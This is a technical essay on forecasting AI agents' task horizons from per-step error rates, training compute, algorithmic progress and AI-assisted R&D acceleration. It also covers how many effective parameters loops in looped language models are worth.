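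On this account, the task horizon depends on the amount of relevant training data. If the unlearned share falls as a power of that amount, the horizon rises as a power of it, and developers have trained models on exponentially growing amounts of data. Training on software would then do little for robotics or medical research, which would help to explain why horizons differ so much between domains. The D in a single index would have to count relevant examples, and a trillion tokens of irrelevant text would add almost nothing. Parameters and loops would help only by letting a model learn more from the same examples.

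The unanimous runs support this account, but a third of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon had mixed results, so chance matters too. Data alone also can't explain why the same model gets further when it reasons for longer. Extra reasoning might help with subtasks that the model has half learned and would sometimes get wrong without it.

### When the steps are identical

Sinha and colleagues built a task from steps that are all alike, to separate the number of steps from their difficulty. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, it gets a word and has to look up the number and add it to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning, so a model that can do one step has everything it needs to do a hundred.

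They tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. If the error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce this result, far above the error rate on the first step. Larger models lasted for many more turns, and the benefit of size showed no sign of running out.

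The error rate rose as the task went on, and Sinha and colleagues found two causes by rewriting the record of earlier turns. When they made every earlier answer correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so a long context reduces accuracy by itself. Larger models lost less accuracy this way, and those with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost none. When the researchers put wrong answers into the record, accuracy fell further, because the models tended to make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Adding parameters didn't prevent this, but Qwen3 models trained to reason in writing before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

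Written reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could handle in a single turn. Without it, models as large as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add up more than six numbers. Among models that used it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. The constant-hazard formula implies that GPT-5 made an error in about one step in 10,000.

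These differences are smaller on METR's tasks. On the original suite, the same three models (a preview version in Gemini's case) had 80% horizons of 27, 15 and 9 minutes. GPT-5 could carry out 18 times as many steps as Gemini, but its horizon was only three times as long. METR evidently measures more than flawless execution of a known plan, and Sinha and colleagues call improvement on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

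Zhao found that the same step can become harder because it belongs to a longer task. Each step in the experiment multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when they were the whole task, and in 72% when they were the first half of a 48-step task. For gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 steps fell by 31 percentage points when the task grew from 48 steps to 96. Much of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a fresh task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rate fell back to that of the short task.

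Both experiments used artificial tasks, and Zhao's covered two fairly small models. Still, they show that an error rate measured on short tasks can underestimate the rate on long ones, even when the steps are identical. Error rates can rise within a task even though METR's curves seem to show falling hazards, because METR's suite mixes easy tasks with hard ones.

### Recovery from mistakes

Agents often notice a failed test or an error message and try again. The error rate in the formula counts only mistakes that the agent never repairs. If an agent slips on a share m of its steps and recovers from a share c of those slips, then

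e = m × (1 − c)

An agent that makes mistakes on 10% of its steps (m) and corrects 80% of those mistakes (c) has an uncorrected error rate (e) of 2% per step. If it learns to correct 90%, e falls to 1% and its horizon doubles, although it makes mistakes just as often. In samples of transcripts from failed runs, Kwa and colleagues saw that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes, while older ones tended to repeat the failed action. Better correction may explain some of the growth in horizons since 2023, but a success rate alone isn't enough to determine m and c separately.

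The token budget also directly affects e when an agent can recover from mistakes, because checking its work, finding a fault and redoing a step all use tokens. If the agent runs out of tokens before it finishes doing so, a mistake that it could have repaired becomes final.

### One error rate for every input

The constant-hazard formula supports a single index only if parameters, loops, training data and tokens all act through the same error rate:

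H_q ≈ ln(1/q) / e(N, r, D, T)

Two systems with the same e would then have the same horizon at 50%, 80% and 99% success, and a system that leads at one success rate would lead at all of them. But METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro and a shorter 80% horizon. The estimate of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is uncertain enough that this could be noise.

The running-total experiment raises a more basic difficulty, because extra parameters reduced the errors caused by a long context but not those caused by earlier mistakes, which written reasoning removed. Sinha and colleagues didn't test looped models, so their results don't show which errors a loop would reduce. If agents on real tasks make both kinds of error, the number of parameters that a thousand tokens of reasoning can replace will depend on how common each kind is, which changes with task length.

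## Task horizon as a function of parameters and training compute

If an agent's error rate per step falls as a power of compute, its task horizon rises as the same power. In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues derived a power law between horizon and compute without making assumptions about steps or errors. They started from the exponential growth of task horizons and of compute at AI companies. If both trends are steady, horizon must be a power of compute. They wanted to know how far horizons would fall behind METR's trend if developers could no longer expand their compute at the old pace.

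### From two trends to a power law

To H = F(A × C), which relates task horizon to training compute C and the algorithmic multiplier A, they add a second equation for how fast algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − b) × X^λ

X is the compute a company uses for experiments, and λ sets how much faster research goes when there is more of it. The constant b makes ideas harder to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of A, which is proportional to X^λ / A^b. If X stayed fixed, that rate would fall as A rose. It can hold steady only if X^λ grows as fast as A^b, so in the long run

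growth of A = (λ/b) × growth of X

While compute grows as quickly as it has, algorithmic progress gets halfway to this steady rate within months.

Let γ be the elasticity, the percentage change in horizon for a 1% change in effective compute, A × C. Then

growth of H = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

These growth rates are logarithmic, so a quantity that quadruples every year grows at twice the rate of one that doubles. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's total research compute, R. C and X then both grow at the same rate as R, and

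growth of H = γ × (1 + λ/b) × growth of R

Horizons and research compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Since λ and b are constants, γ must have been constant as well, and only a power law has a constant elasticity:

H = k × (A × C)^γ

It follows that if the exponential growth rate of compute halves, so does that of horizons. For example, if a company's horizons grow 3.4-fold a year while its compute quadruples, they will grow about 1.8-fold a year once its compute only doubles.

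For the compute trend, the researchers estimated OpenAI's spending from 2018 to 2025, partly from its tax filings, and converted dollars into operations. To do this, they had to guess which chips OpenAI used, how heavily it used them and what it paid. On a logarithmic plot, OpenAI's compute and its models' task horizons rose at nearly the same rate.

### What the derivation assumes

The two trends aren't enough to establish a power law. METR's line would have been just as straight if γ had risen over the years and algorithmic progress had slowed enough to offset it. The second equation rules this out by tying algorithmic progress to compute, so the power law depends on a theory of research as well as on the data.

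In that theory, compute is the only input to research. Researchers' labour is left out on the assumption that companies have more ideas than they have compute to test. This rules out what forecasters call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms so effectively that progress keeps accelerating without extra compute. Whitfill and colleagues say their model holds only until such a process begins.

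A version of the model that includes human researchers gives labour about two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic research, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. In this version, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small partly because the number of human researchers grows slowly. If AI agents do much of the research, labour can grow far faster than the staff, at a rate that depends on the same abilities the model is supposed to predict.

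The assumption of fixed shares could also fail. A company that moved compute from experiments to training could lengthen its models' horizons for a while without increasing its total compute, although its algorithms would later improve more slowly.

### The Llama and Qwen test

If task horizon follows a power law in training compute, models built with the same algorithms should fall on a rising straight line when the logarithm of horizon is plotted against the logarithm of training compute. A family with better algorithms should fall on a parallel line further to the left. This is the sideways-shift test with training compute in place of tokens.

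Whitfill and colleagues ran the test on two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes several sizes developed with nearly the same methods. The researchers inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores, using the method of METR's domain study. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, but less carefully than METR normally does, and they advise giving those results less weight.

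This produced 30 data points, each for one model on one set of tasks. The researchers fitted one slope to all 30, with a separate intercept for each combination of model family and task set. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for those intercepts (R² = 0.906), over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

The paper estimates γ at about 0.454. Ten times the training compute would then make the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon would take 4.6 times the compute.

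The points level off somewhat at the top, perhaps because Meta trained all three Llama models, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, on the same text. Training compute is about 6ND, so with D fixed it rises only with N. The Llama comparison therefore measures the effect of parameters alone, whereas the developers of the models in METR's trend probably increased parameters and text together.

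To correct for this, the researchers used the Chinchilla formula to predict each model's loss from its number of parameters and amount of training text. They then calculated the least compute that could reach the same loss if it were split optimally between model size and training text. With this adjusted compute on the horizontal axis, R² rose to 0.949.

The adjustment matters because adding parameters shrinks one term of the Chinchilla formula, but another term shrinks only with more text. The table uses the formula's standard constants and a fixed corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about what Meta used, and then applies the slope of 0.454.

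| Step | Raw compute | Adjusted compute | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 70 billion parameters | × 8.8 | × 17 | × 3.6 |
| 70 to 405 billion parameters | × 5.8 | × 5.2 | × 2.1 |
| 405 billion to unlimited parameters | unlimited | × 17 | × 3.6 |

The first step lengthens the horizon more than its raw compute would predict, because the smallest model was trained on far more text than suits its size. By the second step, the elasticity of horizon with respect to parameters has dropped from about 0.59 to 0.43. In the last row, the text term keeps the horizon below about four times that of the 405-billion-parameter model, however large the model gets. These are predictions from a formula for loss, and nobody has measured horizons near that limit. But they show how much the horizon can depend on the split between parameters and text, which a raw count of operations leaves out.

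The evidence for the power law is limited. The 30 points come from two families, and the same models appear several times, so the points aren't independent. Some flattening remains after the adjustment. When the researchers let γ decline as compute grows, R² rose to 0.972, though a more flexible curve would be expected to fit better. They describe the results as broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive. Both families date from 2024 and lack the heavy training in written reasoning that later models received, so later models could have a different slope.

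### Why comparisons across release dates give a steeper slope

An earlier, rougher estimate comes from the July 2025 blog post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, which plots METR's 50% horizons against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models released in different years. The fitted slope is 0.694, which gives the fivefold increase in the title. With only the GPT models, the slope falls to 0.509, but that fit uses just four points.

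| Comparison | Elasticity | Horizon gain from 10 times the compute | Compute needed to double the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families | 0.454 | 2.8-fold | 4.6-fold |
| GPT models released in different years | 0.509 | 3.2-fold | 3.9-fold |
| Many developers' models released in different years | 0.694 | 4.9-fold | 2.7-fold |

Later models usually have better algorithms as well as more compute, and a plot against compute alone credits compute with both. Qwen2 72B, for example, took about as much compute to train as the older GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon. If H depends on A × C, the slope in such a plot is

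measured slope = γ × (1 + growth of A / growth of C)

A true elasticity of 0.454 would look like 0.694 if algorithms became about 3.4 times more efficient for every tenfold increase in compute. The post warns of this problem and describes its result as the combined effect of ten times the compute and an unknown improvement in algorithms.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the same reasoning in reverse to estimate algorithmic progress. In METR's original trend, horizons grow 3.4-fold a year. With an elasticity of 0.454, that requires effective compute to grow about 15-fold a year. After removing the growth in physical compute, they attribute a 3.5-fold annual gain to algorithms. The 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold, so the split between compute and algorithms is very uncertain even if the power law is right.

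Other things besides algorithms changed with release date. According to Epoch AI, developers began using more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and longer written reasoning within the same few months. On three of its four capability measures, reasoning models made a sudden gain and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Because the three changes happened together, a plot of capability against date can't separate their effects.

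Reinforcement learning also makes C harder to define. Commenters on the July 2025 post pointed out that DeepSeek's R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both trained heavily with reinforcement learning, lie above a line through the older GPT models. An operation used for practising tasks may lengthen the horizon more than one used for predicting text, and the best mixture of the two isn't publicly known. One commenter estimated that reinforcement learning uses about 12% of a chip's arithmetic capacity, compared with about 40% for ordinary training. If so, two developers could use the same chips for the same time and report operation counts that differ by a factor of about three.

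The July 2025 post also found that horizon correlates better with release date than with training compute (for compute, R² was 0.73). This would be expected if horizon depends on A × C, because release date is a proxy for both factors, while compute is only one of them. Errors in the compute estimates would weaken the correlation further. But release date can't be the underlying cause, because the three Llama 3.1 models came out together and the larger ones have longer horizons.

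### Effective compute as an index

Effective compute seems the natural remedy because it accounts for algorithmic progress as well as training compute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a prominent forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, uses it to forecast when AI will be able to do all of a leading developer's coding. Extending METR's trend by calendar date would implicitly assume that compute and research labour keep growing at their old rates. The model instead assigns effective compute to each past date and extends the relation between effective compute and horizon to a horizon that the forecasters consider long enough for full automation. This gives the effective compute required, and a separate simulation of chips, researchers and AI assistance estimates when a developer will reach it.

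The model does not provide independent evidence that effective compute predicts task horizon. It estimates the effective compute of past AI models by simulating how algorithms would have improved with human researchers alone. If that simulation gives smooth exponential growth, any horizon trend that is a straight line against time will also be a straight line against the logarithm of effective compute. To test the prediction, researchers would have to measure algorithmic efficiency (A) without using task horizons, for instance by retraining old and new designs at several scales. They could then check whether models with the same product of A and training compute (C) have equal horizons.

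The forecasters also disagree with Whitfill and colleagues about the shape of the curve. By default, each doubling of the horizon in the AI Futures model needs less additional effective compute than the one before. The forecasters argue that some future AI will outperform people on tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite at some finite amount of compute, which a power law doesn't allow. The flattening in the Llama and Qwen data suggests instead that doublings get harder.

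A single index could work under either answer, because F only has to keep increasing, whether it bends upwards or downwards. Forecasts depend much more on the shape of the curve. With the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, the model predicted fully automated coding in 2029. Switching to a pure power law moved the date to 2034, and combining the power law with a recent doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its horizon measure, METR (2026) made the same criticism that the forecast is highly sensitive to how sharply the trend bends upwards, and added that there is little data to settle that.

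Others object that the model shouldn't use effective compute at all, because a straight line in calendar time predicts better. They compare the trend with Moore's law, the decades-long exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. In one informal check, that growth tracked calendar time more closely than it tracked the chip industry's annual revenue and investment, and slightly more closely than it tracked cumulative investment. Perhaps a technology's feedback loops and growing difficulties roughly cancel out, so modeling only some of them gives a worse forecast than modeling none.

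Defenders of effective compute reply that if a collapse in investment would end the trend, a moderate fall should slow it. They also say that chips are a poor comparison, because manufacturers get more efficient as they produce more units, whereas a model's horizon depends on the resources that went into training it.

While inputs grow steadily, a model's release date is an excellent proxy for all of them, and adding uncertain estimates of compute and algorithms can make a forecast worse. But release date can't distinguish between two models released on the same day, and it can't be used to predict what happens when an input's growth rate changes.

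### The 2025 forecast and the 2026 acceleration

OpenAI's spending plans, as reported in the press in September 2025, implied that its compute would grow at close to the historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. Under the power law, this slowdown delays the projected date of a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years relative to the simple trend. Delays are longest for the most demanding milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute slows. In the version where γ declines, a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

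Horizons have since grown much faster than either path. If the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 continued from 27 hours, public models would reach one month of work, about 167 hours, in the autumn of 2027. This is a naive extrapolation. The 2025 forecast predicted a slowdown starting no earlier than 2028, so its central claim remains untested. But its derivation treated the growth rate of horizons as constant, and the rate has changed.

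With an elasticity of 0.454, effective compute would have to grow about 160-fold a year for horizons to grow tenfold a year, as they do now. If physical training compute still grew roughly fourfold a year, as it did earlier, algorithms would have to improve almost 40-fold a year, compared with the paper's estimate of 3.5-fold. It seems more likely that the elasticity is higher for models trained heavily in reasoning, or that some of the growth comes from inputs not included in A × C.

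Several forecasters had expected the fast growth to be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's January 2026 update, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of developers' compute and could no longer expand so quickly. Kokotajlo had made a similar argument in December 2025. Growth was still tenfold a year in the November figures, with no clear sign of that slowdown.

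The best outside evidence on what drives progress inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data on Anthropic's models, training compute, headcount and use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

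This conclusion was based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of doing the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models make this reading hard to defend.

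*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes were more important in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

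If METR is right about the cause, the premise that compute is the only input to research no longer holds at Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how large the effect of AI labour would have to be. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so if its growth rate doubles while training compute grows no faster, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. If labour and experimental compute matter about equally in finding better algorithms, labour must increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

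In that case, a forecaster could still write H = F(A × C), but could no longer predict A from a company's compute budget. Whitfill has since returned to the possibility that the 2025 paper set aside, in a note with Tom Cunningham that METR published in July 2026. The note discusses a paper that models whether AI's contribution to AI research could make progress accelerate by itself.

Another possible explanation for the speed-up at Anthropic is that it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, points out that progress at OpenAI also roughly doubled in pace when it introduced reasoning models in mid-to-late 2024. AI agents were too weak then to be the cause. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, which is consistent with this explanation.

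The timing of METR's horizon trend gives this account some support. METR's January 2026 estimates already showed the faster growth among models released since 2024, so most of the acceleration came before the period in which METR credits AI assistance at Anthropic. Both explanations could be true if a new training method caused the first acceleration and AI labour is sustaining the second.

More research labour raises A and can leave the rest of the index's formula unchanged, whereas a new training method may change how much each unit of compute is worth. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's finding strong evidence against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments prevents labour from speeding up research, although that shortage could still appear later. Davidson also raises the possibility that much algorithmic progress consists of methods that work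 only at large scale. A would then depend on C, and a developer with little compute couldn't make up for it with better algorithms, although the product A × C assumes that it can.

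## How many parameters a loop is worth

The power law between task horizon and training compute comes from models that run each layer once per token. A looped model performs more operations with the same parameters, so a forecaster applying the power law to it has to decide how much the extra operations count. Researchers usually convert loops into effective parameters, the size of an unlooped model that reaches the same loss after training on the same text. In most experiments so far, running a layer twice has been worse than having two different layers, so a plain count of operations would usually overstate how much a looped model gains from its loops.

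### Inside a looped model

Most of the looped language models in these studies have three parts. The opening layers, or prelude, run once and turn the incoming text into an internal state. A block of middle layers then runs r times, and each pass starts from the state that the last one produced. The closing layers, or coda, run once and turn the final state into a prediction of the next token. In symbols,

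s₀ = P(x)

s_t = R(s₀, s_(t−1)) for t = 1, 2, …, r

prediction = C(s_r)

where x is the text so far and P, R and C are the prelude, the looped block and the coda. The block receives the prelude's output, s₀, on every pass along with the latest state. When Schwethelm and colleagues removed this link from a small test model, training failed: the loss was 7.40, compared with 2.79 with the link in place.

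Loops can also make training unstable. Part of each pass multiplies the state by a learned matrix. If the matrix stretches some component of the state by a factor of 1.2, 16 passes stretch it about 18-fold. In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) found that the stretching factor was 1 or more in the runs that broke down and stayed below 1 in the runs that succeeded. Their design, also called Parcae, forces it below 1.

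Looping saves memory for parameters but not for attention, because the model stores separate attention entries for each pass. Schwethelm and colleagues calculate that a model with 1.1 billion parameters that runs 16 of its 20 layers eight times needs 6.4 times as many operations per token as the same model without looping. With contexts of about 4,000 tokens, an 80-gigabyte chip can process 16 texts at once, compared with 105 without looping.

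### Three conversions

The proposed formulas all start from the same expression,

N_eff = N_once + g(r) × N_rec

where N_once and N_rec are again the parameters outside and inside the loop, and g(r) is the number of different blocks that r passes through one block are worth. They differ in g:

- linear: g(r) = r
- power law: g(r) = r^φ
- bounded: g(r) = 1 + κ₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/κ₂))

The linear version makes effective parameters grow exactly as fast as operations, so it agrees with a plain operation count. The power law reduces to the linear version when φ = 1, and when φ = 0 repeating the block adds nothing. The bounded version, from Chen and colleagues, has a ceiling of 1 + κ₁ blocks.

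Prairie and colleagues used the linear version, but their results don't show that a repeated layer is as good as a new one. They fitted the loss formula separately to models with 140 million and 370 million parameters, and got a lowest possible loss of 2.66 for the smaller and 2.44 for the larger. According to those fits, no number of loops and no amount of training text would bring the smaller model down to 2.44. Within one model size, the formula predicted the loss of a longer training run to within about 1%, but it doesn't give a way to convert loops into parameters that holds across sizes.

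### Twenty layers, four ways

Schwethelm and colleagues measured that exchange rate with models that pass each token through 20 layers, counting repeats. Every model had two opening and two closing layers. The 16 steps in between came from 16 different layers, eight layers run twice, four layers run four times, or two layers run eight times. At a given width, the four designs need almost the same number of operations per token but store very different numbers of parameters. The 116 training runs covered a range of widths at six compute budgets.

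The fitted φ was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. The table compares the designs at equal width, except in the last column, which compares the best model of each design at equal training compute.

| Passes through the block | Layers in the block | Stored parameters | Effective parameters | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 100% | 100% | none |
| 2 | 8 | 61% | about 75% | 0.03 to 0.06 |
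| 4 | 4 | 41% | about 58% | 0.05 to 0.08 |
| 8 | 2 | 31% | about 46% | 0.09 to 0.12 |

The third row shows why the model with 410 million parameters mentioned earlier performs like one with 580 million. Suppose an unlooped model has a billion parameters in 20 layers of 50 million each. The version with four passes stores only eight layers, four looped and four unlooped. These hold 400 million parameters, and the link that feeds the prelude's output into the block adds about 8 million. Four passes make each looped layer worth 4^0.46, or about 1.9 layers, so the model is worth 4 + 4 × 1.9, or about 11.6 layers, which is 580 million parameters. But every token passes through 2 + 4 × 4 + 2 = 20 layers, so training takes as much compute as for the billion-parameter model. Together, the 12 repeated layer computations add as much as 3.6 new layers, so each is worth about 30% of a new layer.

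The formula fitted the 116 runs worse with φ = 0 (loops add nothing) than with φ = 0.46, and worse still with φ = 1 (each pass is worth a full new block). The estimate was fairly stable, at 0.44 for the smaller budgets alone and 0.49 for the larger ones. Repeating part of the experiment with 18 and 24 layers gave a pooled value of 0.47. The researchers also trained one pair of models with about 20 times the largest budget. The model with four passes had a loss 0.061 higher than the unlooped one, which is within the range in the table.

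### The exponent depends on the training method

Fully training a looped model requires tracing errors back through every pass. Many developers save computation by tracing them through only the last few, a shortcut called truncated backpropagation. When Schwethelm and colleagues traced errors through the last half of the passes, they saved about 30% of the training operations per token and used them to train on more text. The extra text lowered the loss, but each loop became less useful, with φ falling to 0.38, compared with 0.45 for full backpropagation at the same compute budgets.

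Hyperconnections had the opposite effect on φ. They carry two parallel versions of the internal state from one pass to the next and let the model learn how to mix them. The loss fell and φ rose to 0.65. Some models with two passes matched or beat unlooped models at the same compute. The unlooped models didn't have hyperconnections, though, so some of the gain may come from the connections rather than from better looping.

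The 410-million-parameter model would be worth about 540 million parameters with truncated training and 690 million with hyperconnections. A forecaster who knows only the model's size and number of loops can't tell which figure applies.

In *Truncate or Not?*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the number of passes and the number of trained passes separately, in nearly 600 training runs with up to 16 passes. They found that the shortcut makes sense when the number of passes is already fixed. For eight passes, the best choice under their formula is to train only the last two, which reaches the same loss with about a third less compute. But a developer who can choose the number of passes does better with fewer, all of them trained. Four fully trained passes used the same compute as eight with only the last two trained, and gave a lower loss at all five model sizes.

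### A ceiling on looping

With a power law, enough loops could make a small model equal to one of any size. Schwethelm and colleagues treat their power law as an approximation that holds before the gains level off. Chen and colleagues, at Meta, tested the three conversions on data that extended further. They fitted each one to models with up to eight passes and used it to predict the loss of models with 16. The typical error was 0.257 for the linear version, 0.031 for the power law and 0.009 for the bounded version. The linear version's error is more than twice the largest gap between looped and unlooped models in the table above. The bounded version also gave the smallest errors on model sizes and amounts of text left out of the fit.

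Xiong and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different bounded formula. For fully trained loops it is

g(r) = e^(c × (1 − r^(−k)))

with c about 1.11 and k about 1.26, so g can't exceed e^1.11, or about 3. They suggest a reason for the ceiling: a fixed number of parameters can store only a limited amount of information, however often the model uses them.

The two bounded formulas have ceilings of different heights. The table gives g, the number of different blocks that one looped block is worth, calculated from each study's published constants.

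| Conversion | 2 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Prairie and colleagues) | 2.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 | none |
| Power law (Schwethelm and colleagues) | 1.38 | 1.89 | 2.60 | none |
| Bounded (Chen and colleagues) | 1.19 | 1.32 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Bounded (Xiong and colleagues) | 1.91 | 2.50 | 2.80 | 3.04 |

The constants for Chen and colleagues come from a joint fit to ordinary and sparse models, but the row applies them to a model that uses all its parameters on every token. Their models also loop a larger share of the layers. Xiong and colleagues followed the architecture and training recipe of Schwethelm and colleagues and still found that two passes were worth much more. One reason may be that the unlooped models used for comparison were as deep as the looped ones in the 20-layer experiment but shallower in the later study, so some of the gain attributed to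 looping may come from depth.

These differences would matter for a large model. The hypothetical model used earlier to count operations has 8 billion parameters and runs 7 billion of them four times, so it needs as many operations per token as an unlooped model with 29 billion parameters, excluding attention. Its effective size is about 10 billion parameters with the constants from Meta, 14 billion with the power law and 19 billion with the formula from Xiong and colleagues. Going from four loops to eight nearly doubles the operations but raises the effective size by only 3%, 35% or 11%, respectively. These effective-size estimates all extrapolate from models with at most about a billion parameters.

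Looping can add more to a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. In the formula that Chen and colleagues fitted, κ₁ and κ₂ both grow as m^(−0.33), where m is the share of parameters used for each token. If m is one eighth, both are about twice as large as in a model that uses all its parameters, and the most that looping can add rises from 0.37 to 0.73 of the block's active parameters. The researchers also measured how many different experts each token reached. In models with eight times as many experts as a token uses in one pass, a token reached only 1.7 times as many over eight passes as in a single pass, so later passes mostly reused earlier experts.

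### When developers would choose to loop

If unlooped models make better use of training compute, developers need another reason to loop, which is usually memory. On a phone or a single chip, the number of parameters may be fixed, so extra training compute can go only to more loops or more training text. Prairie and colleagues found that at a fixed size, the best use of a larger compute budget is to increase both. Their looped model with 770 million parameters scored 25.1 on a set of language benchmarks, close to the 25.5 of an unlooped model with 1.3 billion. The looped model ran the middle third of its layers eight times, so it used about 3.3 times as many layers per token as an unlooped model of the same size.

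Xiong and colleagues also found that, for a model of fixed size, the best number of loops grows slowly with training compute. Under their formula, a developer with ten times the compute should use about 1.7 times as many loops and 5.8 times as much text. When the developer can also choose the model's size, not looping is best, though two passes come close. In one comparison, a model with 344 million parameters and two passes used 8% more training compute than the best unlooped model, which had 471 million parameters, and reached a slightly lower loss.

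The same amount of training compute can therefore lead to different losses, depending on whether memory limited the developer. The resulting models would have the same operation count, but their effective parameter counts and amounts of training text would together at least predict which has the lower loss.

### Reasoning and stored knowledge

Effective parameters are estimated from average loss on ordinary text, which mixes many skills. Saunshi and colleagues reported the comparisons mentioned earlier, in which looped models did worse on facts but not on reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues also describe two larger looped models, Huginn by Geiping and colleagues and Ouro by Zhu and colleagues, that often matched much bigger unlooped models on benchmarks but took more compute to train than their size would suggest. Chen and colleagues cite all three groups as evidence that looping particularly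 helps reasoning.

A plausible explanation is that rerunning the same layers cannot supply a fact the model never stored, but can help with a multi-step problem because each pass can build on the previous pass's result. Theory also suggests that some problems need many sequential steps.

The clearest test at scale is a pair of sparse models that Chen and colleagues trained with about the same compute, 1.5 × 10²² operations each. The looped model has 1.3 billion parameters, uses 0.3 billion of them per token, makes five passes and was trained on about 3 trillion tokens. The unlooped model has 2.9 billion parameters, uses 0.6 billion of them per token and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. The scores are percentages.

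| Benchmark | Looped, 1.3 billion | Unlooped, 2.9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 31.8 | 29.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 41.2 | 42.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 42.2 | 46.9 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 9.9 | 13.8 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 27.0 | 39.8 |
| Average of all 14 benchmarks | 46.9 | 50.2 |

The models are level on the two reasoning benchmarks combined, at just over 36%, but the looped model is almost 13 points behind on TriviaQA. It also needs about 1.8 times as many operations to produce each token.

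The unlooped model was trained on twice as much text, which may explain part of its advantage on facts. But a single index of parameters, loops and training text should already account for the extra text, and no such index can rate two models equal on reasoning but not on facts. The two reasoning benchmarks are a small sample, though, and could miss a modest difference between the models.

The smaller models of Schwethelm and colleagues give less support for the split. The researchers refitted φ using the loss on correct answers and got 0.58 for questions about stored knowledge and 0.71 for questions about a passage in the prompt. The gap is in the expected direction, but the intervals overlap. On mathematics problems and simple reasoning puzzles, the differences between designs were too noisy to fit, so the results can't show whether a loop is worth more on reasoning.

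### Extra loops at run time

The conversions above apply to models that run as many loops at inference as they did in training. A user can also set a trained model to run more loops, which adds inference compute without further training. If adding loops kept improving results indefinitely, loops would be an alternative to a longer chain of thought, and users could choose how many to run for each problem.

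Prairie and colleagues prepared their models for this by varying the number of loops during training around a chosen average. They then tested the finished models with up to 24 loops and found that the loss followed

L = L_floor + a × e^(−b × r_run / r_train)

where r_run is the number of loops in use, r_train is the average in training, and a and b are fitted constants. The last term shrinks quickly, and the gains had mostly ended by the time r_run reached r_train. The floor depends on training, so a user can't lower it by running more loops.

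Huginn's accuracy on mathematics problems flattens in the same way. *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that the 3.5-billion-parameter model solved 26.7% of GSM8K problems with 8 loops, 38.2% with 16, 39.1% with 32 and 39.7% with 64. Going from 16 loops to 64 roughly quadruples the work per token and raises accuracy by 1.5 percentage points.

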